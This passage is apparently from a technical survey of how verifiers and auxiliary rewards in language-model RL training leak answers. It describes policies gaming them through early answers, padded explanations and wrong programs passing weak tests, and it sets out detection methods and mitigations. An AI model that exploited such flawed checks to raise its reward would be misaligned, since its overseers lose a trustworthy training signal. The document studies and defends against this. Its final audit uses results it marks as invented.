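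Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, protect a holdout set, which is data kept back to check results found on a training set. The analyst can examine the training set freely but reaches the holdout only through an algorithm called Thresholdout. For each quantity the analyst asks about, such as a classifier's accuracy, the algorithm does the following:

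1. It computes the average on both sets.
2. If the two differ by less than a slightly randomized threshold, it returns the training average. The analyst learns only that the two are close.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout average with random noise added and deducts one from a budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

If the holdout examples are drawn independently from the same source as future data, the number of queries can grow exponentially with the holdout size n, as long as fewer than roughly n² of them overfit. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) tries to overcome this limit.

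Dwork and colleagues also prove a rule for any procedure with short outputs. If a fixed analysis would mislead with probability β, an analysis chosen after seeing k bits of output about the same data misleads with probability at most 2^k × β. Ten bits can turn a one-in-a-million risk into about one in a thousand.

Dwork and colleagues ran an experiment with random labels, so no classifier could truly do better than 50%. The analyst kept attributes that correlated with the labels in the same direction on both the training and holdout sets, then combined 500 of them. The resulting classifier scored over 63% on an ordinary holdout because the analyst had already used that holdout to choose the attributes. Thresholdout prevented this overestimate, although the researchers used a lower threshold and less noise than their proof requires.

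### Why these guarantees don't cover training

Developers can use both mechanisms to choose settings or checkpoints on held-out problems. Inside training, however, several of the assumptions fail.

Both theorems are about averages over many independent examples. They show that a score of 61% reflects real performance, but they don't show that any single label stays secret. An answer leak on the counting problem involves only one answer, so the theorems don't apply to it.

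Thresholdout's budget also relies on overfitting being occasional. Thousands of gradient steps on the same problems push a policy toward whatever scores well on those problems, and the verifier returns an exact verdict every time. If trainers added noise to the verdicts without a budget, repeated attempts would average the noise away, but adding a budget as well would eventually stop the scoring.

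The Ladder would withhold too much feedback. If it tracked the best result on each problem, no later rollout could improve on the first correct one on the counting problem. After that, right and wrong rollouts would get the same feedback and GRPO would give them all an advantage of zero, so the policy could not progress from solving the problem occasionally to solving it reliably.

### When problems share parameters

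So far we have treated each problem separately, but the policy uses the same parameters for all of them, so a reward on one problem also changes its behaviour on others. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, studied how this affects wrong answers that a checker accepts. They used 64 single-digit multiplication problems, with the 100 two-digit strings as possible answers, and a transformer with 101,706 parameters, small enough that they could compute the probability of every answer exactly.

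For each problem, the checker accepted the correct product and one wrong string. The number of accepted wrong answers was always 64, but in some runs every problem accepted a different string and in others they all accepted the same one. The main measure was the share of the probability on accepted answers that fell on the wrong one. These are averages over ten runs:

| Problems that accept the same wrong string | Wrong share of accepted answers | True accuracy |
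|---|---|---|
| Before training | 12.8% | 44.1% |
| 1 of 64 | 2.5% | 97.4% |
| All 64 | 16.0% | 84.0% |

A simplified calculation shows why sharing matters. Suppose m problems accept the string "97", the policy is equally likely to write it on all 64, and V is the share of all rollouts that pass. Writing "97" has an advantage of 1 − V where the checker accepts it and −V where the checker rejects it. The sum is

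m(1 − V) − (64 − m)V = m − 64V

so "97" spreads if the share of problems that accept it exceeds the pass rate. With m = 48, the sum is +16 at a pass rate of 50% and −9.6 at 90%. The same string can therefore spread early in training and die out later. In the full formula, Li and colleagues weight each problem by how likely the policy is to write the string there and by how strongly an update on one problem affects the other. They found other effects of similar size, so the formula indicates a direction and not an exact threshold.

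When each problem had its own copy of the model, the number of problems that accepted the same string no longer mattered. The copies reached 95.9% accuracy even when all 64 problems accepted it.

The rise to 16.0% is not reliable by itself, because the ten runs ended between 2% and 56% and their median was below the starting value. At three times the learning rate, though, the wrong share rose by 60 points when all problems accepted the string and still fell by 10 points when only one did. With GRPO and groups of eight, it rose by 66 points in the first case and fell by 10 in the second. At the two highest learning rates, the string spread even when only one problem accepted it, and accuracy collapsed.

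Li and colleagues also compared two repairs to a checker that accepted one shared string and 64 individual ones. Either repair eliminated 64 accepted wrong answers, but removing the shared string left the policy with 98.7% accuracy, while removing the individual strings left it with 90.9%. At the higher learning rate, the gap was 38 points. Separate parameters for each problem still gave a 6-point gap, so sharing parameters clearly mattered only at the higher rate.

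A penalty for moving away from the original model limits the spread but also holds back useful changes. For strings accepted on only one problem, a strong penalty kept the wrong share from falling and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

The same reasoning may apply to answer leaks. The string "22" is right for few problems, so training on other problems would make the model less likely to produce it. Stating a guess early or listing four candidates can raise a probe's score on almost every problem, so these habits would be more likely to spread. This is an extrapolation, because the experiment tested identical two-digit strings that the researchers had planted during earlier training, not general ways of answering.

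### Recognizing training records in a finished policy

If information about individual problems builds up in the parameters, an outsider may be able to detect it. Lu, Patterson and colleagues (2026), in *Leaky Students*, tested this on models trained to match a larger teacher that had the reference answer in its prompt. The student saw only the problem. Given a problem and its reference answer, their attack tries to tell whether the pair was in the training data:

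1. The attacker trains eight comparison models in the same way on other data.
2. The student writes eight texts with the problem and reference answer in its prompt.
3. For each token, the attacker takes the student's log-probability, given the problem alone and the text so far, and subtracts the highest log-probability from the comparison models.
4. The attacker averages these differences, with negative ones multiplied by 0.04.

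A high result means the student is more confident at some points in the text than any model trained without the pair. Lu and colleagues measured success by AUROC, the chance that a random training pair gets a higher result than a random pair not used in training. Random guessing would give 0.5. Across 15 students trained on mathematics, medicine or programming, the attack averaged 0.875, while the best earlier method for each student averaged 0.614. A simpler test, based on the probability the student assigns to the reference answer, reached only 0.516 on one mathematics student. The traces were in the text the student generated, and only about 7% of tokens had a positive difference.

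The signal grew during training, with AUROC rising between steps 25 and 100 from 0.726 to 0.877 with a larger teacher and from 0.594 to 0.699 with a self-teacher. Detection still worked when the student's probabilities were hidden. An attack that used only the student's most probable next tokens scored between 0.66 and 0.85.

These results show that training on a record leaves a recognizable trace in the student, but not that the student can recite the answer or has learned a shortcut. All 15 students also improved on separate benchmarks. The trace might come from practising on the problem rather than from the teacher's access to the answer. Repeating the attack on students whose teacher saw only the problems would distinguish between these explanations.

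Lu and colleagues tried two defences, LoRA and DP-LoRA, on the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen student. LoRA trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. DP-LoRA also applies differential privacy, the theory behind Thresholdout, by limiting how much any one record can change those parameters and adding noise.

| Training | Mathematics: AUROC | Mathematics: gain in points | Medicine: AUROC | Medicine: gain in points |
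|---|---|---|---|---|
| All parameters | 0.916 | 5.00 | 0.966 | 3.98 |
| LoRA | 0.646 | 2.50 | 0.787 | 2.46 |
| DP-LoRA | 0.490 | 1.67 | 0.504 | 0.04 |

DP-LoRA reduced the attack to chance level, but on the medical test it also removed nearly all the benefit of training. The mathematics gains are too noisy to compare, since 1.67 points is only four more correct answers out of 240.

### Capping the auxiliary reward

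Limiting every record restricts the useful signal as well as the leak. Trainers can instead leave the final verdict unrestricted and limit only what the auxiliary checks add to it. Rubric Dropout does something similar by omitting criteria at random. *LocalAgent* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sets a fixed limit that applies when the final answer is wrong.

Researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model to judge whether photographs show the same physical object. The model can call a tool that compares selected regions. Besides the reward for a correct answer, it gets rewards for using the tool when appropriate and for following the output format. The researchers label a problem as needing the tool if the starting model answers it correctly only with the tool's output, so the tool reward also depends on the correct answer. The model can earn that reward by calling the tool and ignoring its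 output.

Let a be the sum of the weighted auxiliary rewards. A correct rollout receives the reward for its answer plus a. For a wrong one, the method replaces a with

max(min(a, δ), −ε)

where δ = 0.06 is the most that the auxiliary rewards can add and ε = 0.12 is the most they can take away.

To see the effect, suppose that a correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, the tool reward is +0.4 for a call and −0.4 for no call, and correct formatting is worth 0.3. These weights are only for illustration. Four well-formatted rollouts on a problem labelled as needing the tool might score as follows, with each advantage calculated by subtracting the group average:

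| Rollout | Plain sum | Advantage | Capped sum | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, no tool call | 0.9 | +0.55 | 0.90 | +0.71 |
| Wrong, tool call | 0.7 | +0.35 | 0.06 | −0.13 |
| Wrong, no tool call | −0.1 | −0.45 | −0.10 | −0.29 |
| Wrong, no tool call | −0.1 | −0.45 | −0.10 | −0.29 |

Training with the plain sum makes the wrong answer in the second row more likely because the rollout called the tool, while training with the cap makes that rollout less likely.

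The cap is less effective when every rollout is wrong. If two of four wrong rollouts call the tool, the advantages are ±0.4 without the cap and ±0.08 with it. Standard GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, which turns both into ±1, so the cap has no effect on the update and the policy learns from the tool reward alone. Trainers could avoid this by skipping the division.

A stricter cap removes more of the auxiliary signal from failed attempts. Guo and colleagues report these accuracies:

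| Limits for wrong answers | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| δ = 0.06, ε = 0.12 | 80.7% |
| No auxiliary reward or penalty | 79.5% |
| δ = 0.10, ε = 0.20 | 77.1% |

Removing the auxiliary signal lowered performance by 1.2 points, perhaps because the model can learn when to call the tool even from a failed attempt. Loosening the limits lowered it by 3.6 points. The significance tests only compare the full method with a model trained without tools, so the 1.2-point difference could be due to chance.

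A rollout that takes a shortcut to the right answer keeps its full auxiliary reward, so the cap would not stop added probe scores from favouring early answers that happen to be right.

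## Detecting a leak before and during training

A cap limits the damage from a leak but doesn't show whether there is one. Before training, trainers can look for leaks by reading a check's text, running the check on sample responses, or changing the correct answer it was built from. During training, they can compare the model's rewards with an independent measure of its skill. The early tests take fewer resources, but they find only shortcuts that someone thought to look for or that the model already takes before training.

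### Asking a model whether a hint states the answer

In *Beyond Repeated Sampling*, Labiad, Kowalski and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write hints for a 32-billion-parameter model whose parameters stayed fixed. The small model listed up to ten ideas for a problem, the large model made 128 attempts, each with one idea in its prompt, and the small model earned a reward when attempts succeeded. The large model solved 19.0% of 1,000 hard problems at least once in 128 attempts without hints, and 39.2% with them.

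The small model is never given the gold answer, but it could solve a problem itself and put the result in a hint. To check, the team gave a leak judge (a language model with its own prompt) the gold answer and one hint at a time. The judge outputs yes if the hint states the answer or an expression equal to it, and no if the hint gives only methods or a partial setup. A text search would take less compute, but it could wrongly flag a hint because a short answer such as 22 can appear in it by coincidence.

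The judge flagged 0.44% of hints, and 3% of problems had at least one flagged hint. Even if all of those problems were solved only because of the leak, about 17 of the 20 points of improvement would remain. Single attempts with hints succeeded only 2.2% of the time, which also suggests that few hints contained a correct answer, since the large model could have copied it.

This judge looks only for the final answer, so it should flag "16 + 11 − 5" but not the earlier "27 entries, 5 of them duplicates". Trainers with a worked solution can also list the intermediate results that the policy is supposed to find and ask the judge about each one. This is worth doing even when an information barrier hides the solution from the writer, because the writer may still see its results.

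Labiad and colleagues could judge hints separately because the large model received only one per attempt. If a policy receives several sub-questions at once, the judge should read them together, since one can reveal the answer to another. Trainers can also plant answers in clean hints to measure how many of them the judge misses.

### Measuring how predictable the answer becomes

Another test measures how much a text helps a model predict the answer. *One Refiner to Unlock Them All* (Zhou, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used this test while training a model to rewrite questions so that other models answer them more accurately. As with the hints, the rewriter could raise its reward by solving the problem and including the answer in the rewritten question.

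For a gold answer a* of L tokens, a separate model computes the perplexity of the answer after a text x:

PPL(a* | x) = exp(−(1/L) × log P(a* | x))

The perplexity is 1 if the answer is certain and higher if it is less predictable. The perplexity-drop ratio compares the original question x with its rewritten version x′:

ratio = PPL(a* | x) / PPL(a* | x′)

If the ratio exceeds 5, the rewriter loses 1 point. A correct reply is worth 1 point, so a rewrite that leaks the answer and leads to a correct reply scores 0, the same as one that doesn't leak it and leads to a wrong reply.

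In one example, a question asks how many real roots an equation has, and the answer is 7. The answer's perplexity is 35.81 after the original question and 1.10 after a version that adds "It can be shown that the answer is seven", a ratio of 32.6. The ratio is 17.5 for a version that gives the answer as 2³ − 1. A search for the digit 7 would miss both leaks. Rewriting "What is 1+1?" as "Compute the sum of 1 and 1" gives a ratio of only 1.17, because the answer was already predictable from the original wording.

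Zhou and colleagues also tested the ratio on rewrites with planted leaks. At a threshold of 1.5, it caught 96% of the leaks, and 83% of its flags were correct. At a threshold of 10, nearly all flags were correct, but it caught only half of the leaks.

Without the penalty, the rewriter's validation accuracy rose quickly during training and later declined. Final scores were 0.6 to 2.2 points lower than with the penalty across three models and two benchmarks. This pattern fits reward hacking, and counting the leaked answers in both runs would confirm it.

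The formula misses some leaks. Perplexity can't fall below 1, so the ratio can't exceed the answer's original perplexity. If a model gives the right option in a four-way multiple-choice question a probability of 1/4, the ratio is at most 4, which is below the threshold, so a rewrite can state the answer without penalty. Longer answers are harder to flag because perplexity averages over tokens. If a tokenizer splits 22 into two tokens and their joint probability rises from 1/16 to 1, the ratio is √16 = 4, which is also below the threshold.

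A threshold also permits many small leaks. Suppose three hints raise the probability of a one-token answer from 1/64 to 1/16, then to 1/4, and finally to 1. If trainers compare each hint with the text before it, every ratio is 4 and none triggers the penalty. Comparing the full set with the original problem gives a ratio of 64. Even then, a policy can leak up to the threshold on every problem without penalty. Trainers could penalize every increase instead, but this would also penalize useful clarifications, which make the right answer more predictable too. For the same reason, someone should read a flagged text before calling it a leak.

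### Finding where the answer first appears

A solution or rollout should eventually contain the answer, so the test for a leak is how early the answer appears. In *Reasoning that Travels*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) divided stronger models' reasoning into ten parts and gave weaker models a growing share of it. The weaker models either had to answer immediately, as in an answer probe, or could continue reasoning first. For AIME problems, whose answers are whole numbers, the researchers searched the reasoning for the first place the gold answer appeared as a separate number. For other benchmarks, they used a language model to help find it.

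The analysis covered AIME runs in which the stronger model was right and the weaker one gave the right answer at least once. In 94.5% of runs, the weaker model first answered correctly only after the text had stated the answer, if it had to answer immediately. When it could continue reasoning, it reached the answer before the text stated it in 88.1% of runs. The weaker models' own accuracy ranged from 16% to 46%, but their immediate answers were about equally accurate at each point in the text, which suggests that they were reading the number from it.

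On problems like these, a forced probe therefore mostly rewards a rollout for stating the answer. Letting the policy continue from the partial text is a better test of whether the work so far is useful, but it takes more compute. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, 64.4% of the first correct forced answers came before the answer appeared in the text, probably because the models could often choose the right option from knowledge they already had.

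Trainers can record where each rollout first states the answer and where the probe first succeeds. If the two points usually coincide, the probe may be copying the stated answer. They may also coincide when the model has worked out the answer itself, since it would state the answer when it finishes the calculation. Changing the stated number and running the probe again helps distinguish the two cases, because a probe that copies will return the new number.

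An early answer doesn't prove a leak either, because some problems are easy. The answer-first rate accounts for this by comparing solutions written with and without the answer in view. A search for the complete answer can also miss an answer that appears in pieces. On ZebraLogic, whose puzzles have answers with many fields, 40.1% of the first correct forced answers came before the complete solution had appeared. On average, the text already contained 83% of the fields when a forced answer first succeeded.

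### Running the check on an untrained model's responses

The tests so far examine text, but trainers can also run a check on responses from the untrained policy and count how many bad ones it accepts. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) tested whether this count predicts what a check will reward during training. Zhang preregistered the study, fixing the main questions and thresholds before the results were known.

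The programming tasks came from MBPP, which has about three tests per task. A related collection, MBPP+, has about 105 extra tests per task. The audit takes 16 programs per task from the untrained model and calculates

leakiness = programs that pass MBPP but fail MBPP+ / programs that pass MBPP

"Leaky" here means wrong programs can pass the tests, whether or not whoever wrote the tests had seen a solution. Zhang then trained two sets of models on the same 250 tasks, using the original tests to reward one set and the extra tests to reward the other. Each set had five runs of 400 steps with a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

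The audit predicted well on which tasks the original tests would reward programs that failed the extra tests, with a rank correlation of 0.80. On the tasks it had flagged, 45.9% of rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the other tasks. The correlations were similar for two other model families, at 0.81 and 0.70.

A program can fail the extra tests without being wrong. In a detailed review, an estimated 47.6% of the 2,821 rewarded programs that failed them were wrong (95% interval 36.4 to 60.5). The rest failed for other reasons, such as faulty extra tests, invalid inputs or time limits. The estimate started at 69% and fell as the review found more of these cases. Trainers who use a stricter check to audit a weaker one should therefore read some of the cases where the two give different results.

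Despite these errors, the original tests did little measurable harm. Models trained on the extra tests solved only 0.20 percentage points more of the held-out tasks, with an upper bound of 0.75 points. This rules out a large average loss for small models trained for 400 steps, but a small loss is still possible, and larger models or longer training could give different results.

The share of wrongly rewarded programs also stayed at about 15% throughout training, and the untrained models already made most of the same errors. Training evidently preserved existing mistakes rather than teaching the models to exploit the tests. GRPO helps to explain this, because it gives every passing program in a group the same advantage, so the update doesn't favour wrong programs over correct ones that also pass. But in about 12% of the groups with at least one passing program, every program that passed the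 training tests failed the extra ones, so the update reinforced only wrong programs.

The audit shows where a check will reward bad responses, but not how much damage this will do. It also can't detect a shortcut that the untrained model never takes, and it can miss a problem when the sample is small. In each model family, the audit found no problem with one task, although more than half of that task's rewarded programs later failed the extra tests. Only 1 to 4 of the 16 programs in each of those audits had passed the original tests, so there were few passing programs to examine.

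### Testing a check on pairs of known quality

Trainers can write the sample responses themselves, including bad ones that the untrained model would rarely produce. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) did this for a task where a program can compute the quality of an explanation exactly. A set of rules allows or blocks a request according to ten features, such as the user's role and the tool requested. The model must explain each decision by naming the features that caused it. Because there are only 124,416 combinations of feature values, a program can find every minimal set of features that is enough to determine the decision. The true reward combines the share of named features that mattered with the share of a minimal set that the model named.

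The researchers then made faulty versions of this reward. Before training, they tested each version on pairs of explanations whose true rewards they knew. They calculated its selection error, the share of pairs in which it scored the worse explanation higher, counting ties as half. They also recorded whether its scores were, on average, above the true reward (optimistic) or below it (pessimistic).

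Next they trained a 4-billion-parameter model with each version for 150 steps. Its true score on new rule sets was 0.73 before training. Where the last column shows two numbers, they are from two runs.

| What the training reward measured | Selection error | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| The exact reward | 0 | 0.84, 0.91 |
| The exact reward, but with similar features treated as one | 0.030 | 0.84, 0.81 |
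| Whether the explanation named the features that mattered, with no deduction for extra ones | 0.132 | 0.69 |
| The exact reward, with a 15% chance of misreading whether each feature was named | 0.143 | 0.68, 0.65 |
| Whether the named features were enough to fix the decision | 0.208 | 0.67, 0.64 |
| Only whether the decision was right | 0.504 | 0.71 |

The reward in the fifth row led the models to pad their answers with more and more features, because naming every feature is always enough to determine the decision. In one late example, the model named eight features when only three mattered. In the first of the two runs, the faulty reward averaged 0.94 on new rule sets, while the true score was 0.67.

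Checking only the decision had the highest selection error but did less damage than padding. Nearly every rollout had the right decision, so 137 of the 150 steps gave no training signal. To account for this, Arunkumar and colleagues multiply the selection error s by u, the share of steps in which rewards within a group differ:

damage ≈ β × s × u

Trainers can estimate u with a short trial run. In the original experiments, β was 1.81 for optimistic rewards and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. With s = 0.2 and u = 0.6, the predicted loss is 0.22 for an optimistic reward and 0.09 for a pessimistic one.

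These numbers don't carry over to other training setups. In a second implementation, the values of β were 0.565 and 0.175, so the same optimistic reward would have a predicted loss of only 0.07. The direction was more consistent, as the reward that led to padding lowered the true score in all ten repeat runs, and by more than two standard errors in seven of them. Optimistic rewards again did more damage for a given selection error. Selection error is therefore useful for comparing checks, but not for predicting the exact loss.

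Few tasks have an exact reward like this one, but trainers can create pairs by damaging a good response. For an answer probe, they could move the answer to the first line of a sound solution and see whether the score rises. The test covers only the kinds of damage trainers think of. The researchers caught padding before training because their examples included padded explanations.

### Swapping the reference answer

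When a language model grades responses against a reference answer, trainers can replace the reference with a different one and see whether the model's verdicts change. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, January 2026) tested 13 judges this way on four sets of factual questions. Each judge saw either the original reference or the replacement, and a response that either matched it or didn't. The correct verdict depended only on whether the response matched the reference shown.

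These are the accuracies of some of the judges on SciQ, a set of science questions, when the new reference was an answer of the same type taken at random from another question:

| Judge | Original reference | Swapped reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen-3-30B, thinking mode | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

A judge that rejected every response would score 50%. A judge that relied only on its own knowledge would score close to zero, because it would accept the original answer and reject the one that matched the swapped reference. The most common error was rejecting a response that matched the swapped reference, so GPT-4o and Qwen-3-30B were probably rejecting almost everything.

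The judges did much better when the swapped reference matched the answer they would have given without it. The failure therefore comes from a conflict between the reference and the judge's own answer, not from an inability to compare two answers. Changing the prompt helped only partly. For GPT-4o on SciQ, a more direct instruction reduced the loss from 48.7 to 34.1 points, but asking the model to reason first increased it to 66.2.

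A judge that ignores the reference answer matters most on hard training problems, where the judge is more likely to be wrong about the answer. It might reject a correct response even with the reference in its prompt, and the policy would then learn the judge's mistake. If a judge's verdicts never change with the reference, the judge can't leak it, but trainers also can't rely on the judge to apply it.

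A swap can also show how a check of partial work uses the answer. Suppose a grader has the reference answer, 22, in its prompt and scores the step "There are 16 multiples of 6 below 100." If the trainers replace 22 with 27, the score should stay the same, because the step is still correct. If the score falls, the grader is judging the step by the final answer. The score for the finished line "16 + 11 − 5 = 22" may change, since the grader is supposed to compare the result with the reference.

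The same idea underlies the experiments that gave self-teachers solutions to other problems, and Labiad and colleagues applied it to their hints. The large model solved 23.9% of problems with hints from other problems, 39.2% with the right hints and 19.0% with none. Most of the benefit therefore depended on the hint being about the problem. But a leaked answer is also about the problem, so this comparison can't distinguish a leak from good advice, and they still needed the leak judge.

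### Comparing rewards with an independent evaluator

During training, trainers can regularly score the policy with an evaluator that isn't used to compute its reward. In the Rubric Dropout experiments, this evaluator was a stronger judge that cost 20 times as much as the one used for rewards, so using it for every reward would have been too expensive.

Yang and colleagues look for reward hacking by checking whether the weaker and stronger judges' scores diverge during training. A gap alone may mean that one judge is more generous, but a constant bias can't make one score fall while the other rises. On medical questions, the gap widened from 29 to 44 points as the stronger judge's score fell. The stronger judge's errors could also change with the policy's style, so the researchers examined which criteria the weaker judge was wrongly crediting.

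In the programming experiment, the original MBPP tests gave 8.37 points more reward than the extra tests, but the share of wrongly rewarded programs didn't grow during training. A steady gap like this suggests that the check was too lenient from the start, while a widening gap suggests that the policy is learning to exploit it.

A combined score can hide the damage from a leak. When Arunkumar and colleagues tested their padded model on real access rules, it had the highest combined score of all the models. It named nearly every feature that mattered, but only 70% of the features it named mattered, which tied for the lowest percentage. Trainers should therefore track the two measures separately.

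The evaluator also needs independent information. A stronger judge with the same faulty rubric or reference solution may repeat its errors. Where final answers are easy to check, the safest evaluation is to give the policy new problems without hints or sub-questions and mark only its final answers. This catches a loss of skill whatever the cause, but it doesn't distinguish a leak from overfitting or a bad learning rate. Finding the cause requires a second training run without the suspected check.

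Trainers can also search the policy's replies for references to material it never received, such as "the reference solution" or "as the hint says". As with self-teachers, such phrases are only weak evidence of a leak, and a policy that uses a shortcut without mentioning it would pass this test.

### Auditing one sub-question

Trainers could test the earlier sub-question about the overlap ("The two lists hold 27 entries, 5 of them duplicates. How many different numbers are there?") as follows, with invented results:

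1. They ask a leak judge whether the text states 22 or an expression equal to it. The judge says no. They then ask whether the text states any result from 16 + 11 − 5 that the policy should find for itself, and the judge points to the 5.
2. They look for where the 5 first appears. In answer-blind solutions, it comes after a list of the multiples of 18. Here it is already in the question.
3. They measure the perplexity-drop ratio. The probability of 22 is 0.25 after the original problem and 0.96 after the sub-question. If 22 is one token, the ratio is 3.84. This is below 5, so the penalty would miss the leak.
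4. They take 16 replies from the untrained policy, and 15 are correct. When they remove "5 of them duplicates" and supply the two lists instead, only 5 of 16 are correct. Most of the successes therefore depended on being given the overlap.
5. They write three replies of known quality. The best counts the overlap and reaches 22, the second counts it correctly but slips to 21, and the worst only subtracts the given 5 from 27. The check scores them 1, 0 and 1. It ranks one pair correctly, ties one and reverses one, so its selection error is (0 + 0.5 + 1)/3 = 0.5, no better than chance.
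6. They change the 5 to 4 and ask again. In 14 of 16 replies, the policy answers 23, which confirms that it is using the number in the question. This is a reasonable way to answer the question as written, so the fault lies with the question.
7. They run a short training trial. The reward on the sub-question rises from 94% to 100%, but accuracy stays at 25% on new problems such as counting the numbers below 100 divisible by 4 or 10. None of the replies to these problems mentions material that the policy hasn't seen.

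The perplexity-drop ratio, the search for unseen material and the first version of the leak judge all miss the problem. The other tests find it because they check whether the policy has to count the overlap, not just whether the text reveals 22.

A better sub-question is "How many positive integers below 100 are divisible by both 6 and 9?", with answers marked against the correct count, 5. The policy now has to do the counting. The question still reveals that the overlap matters, so the trainers also need to include the original problem, where the policy has to work that out without the hint.
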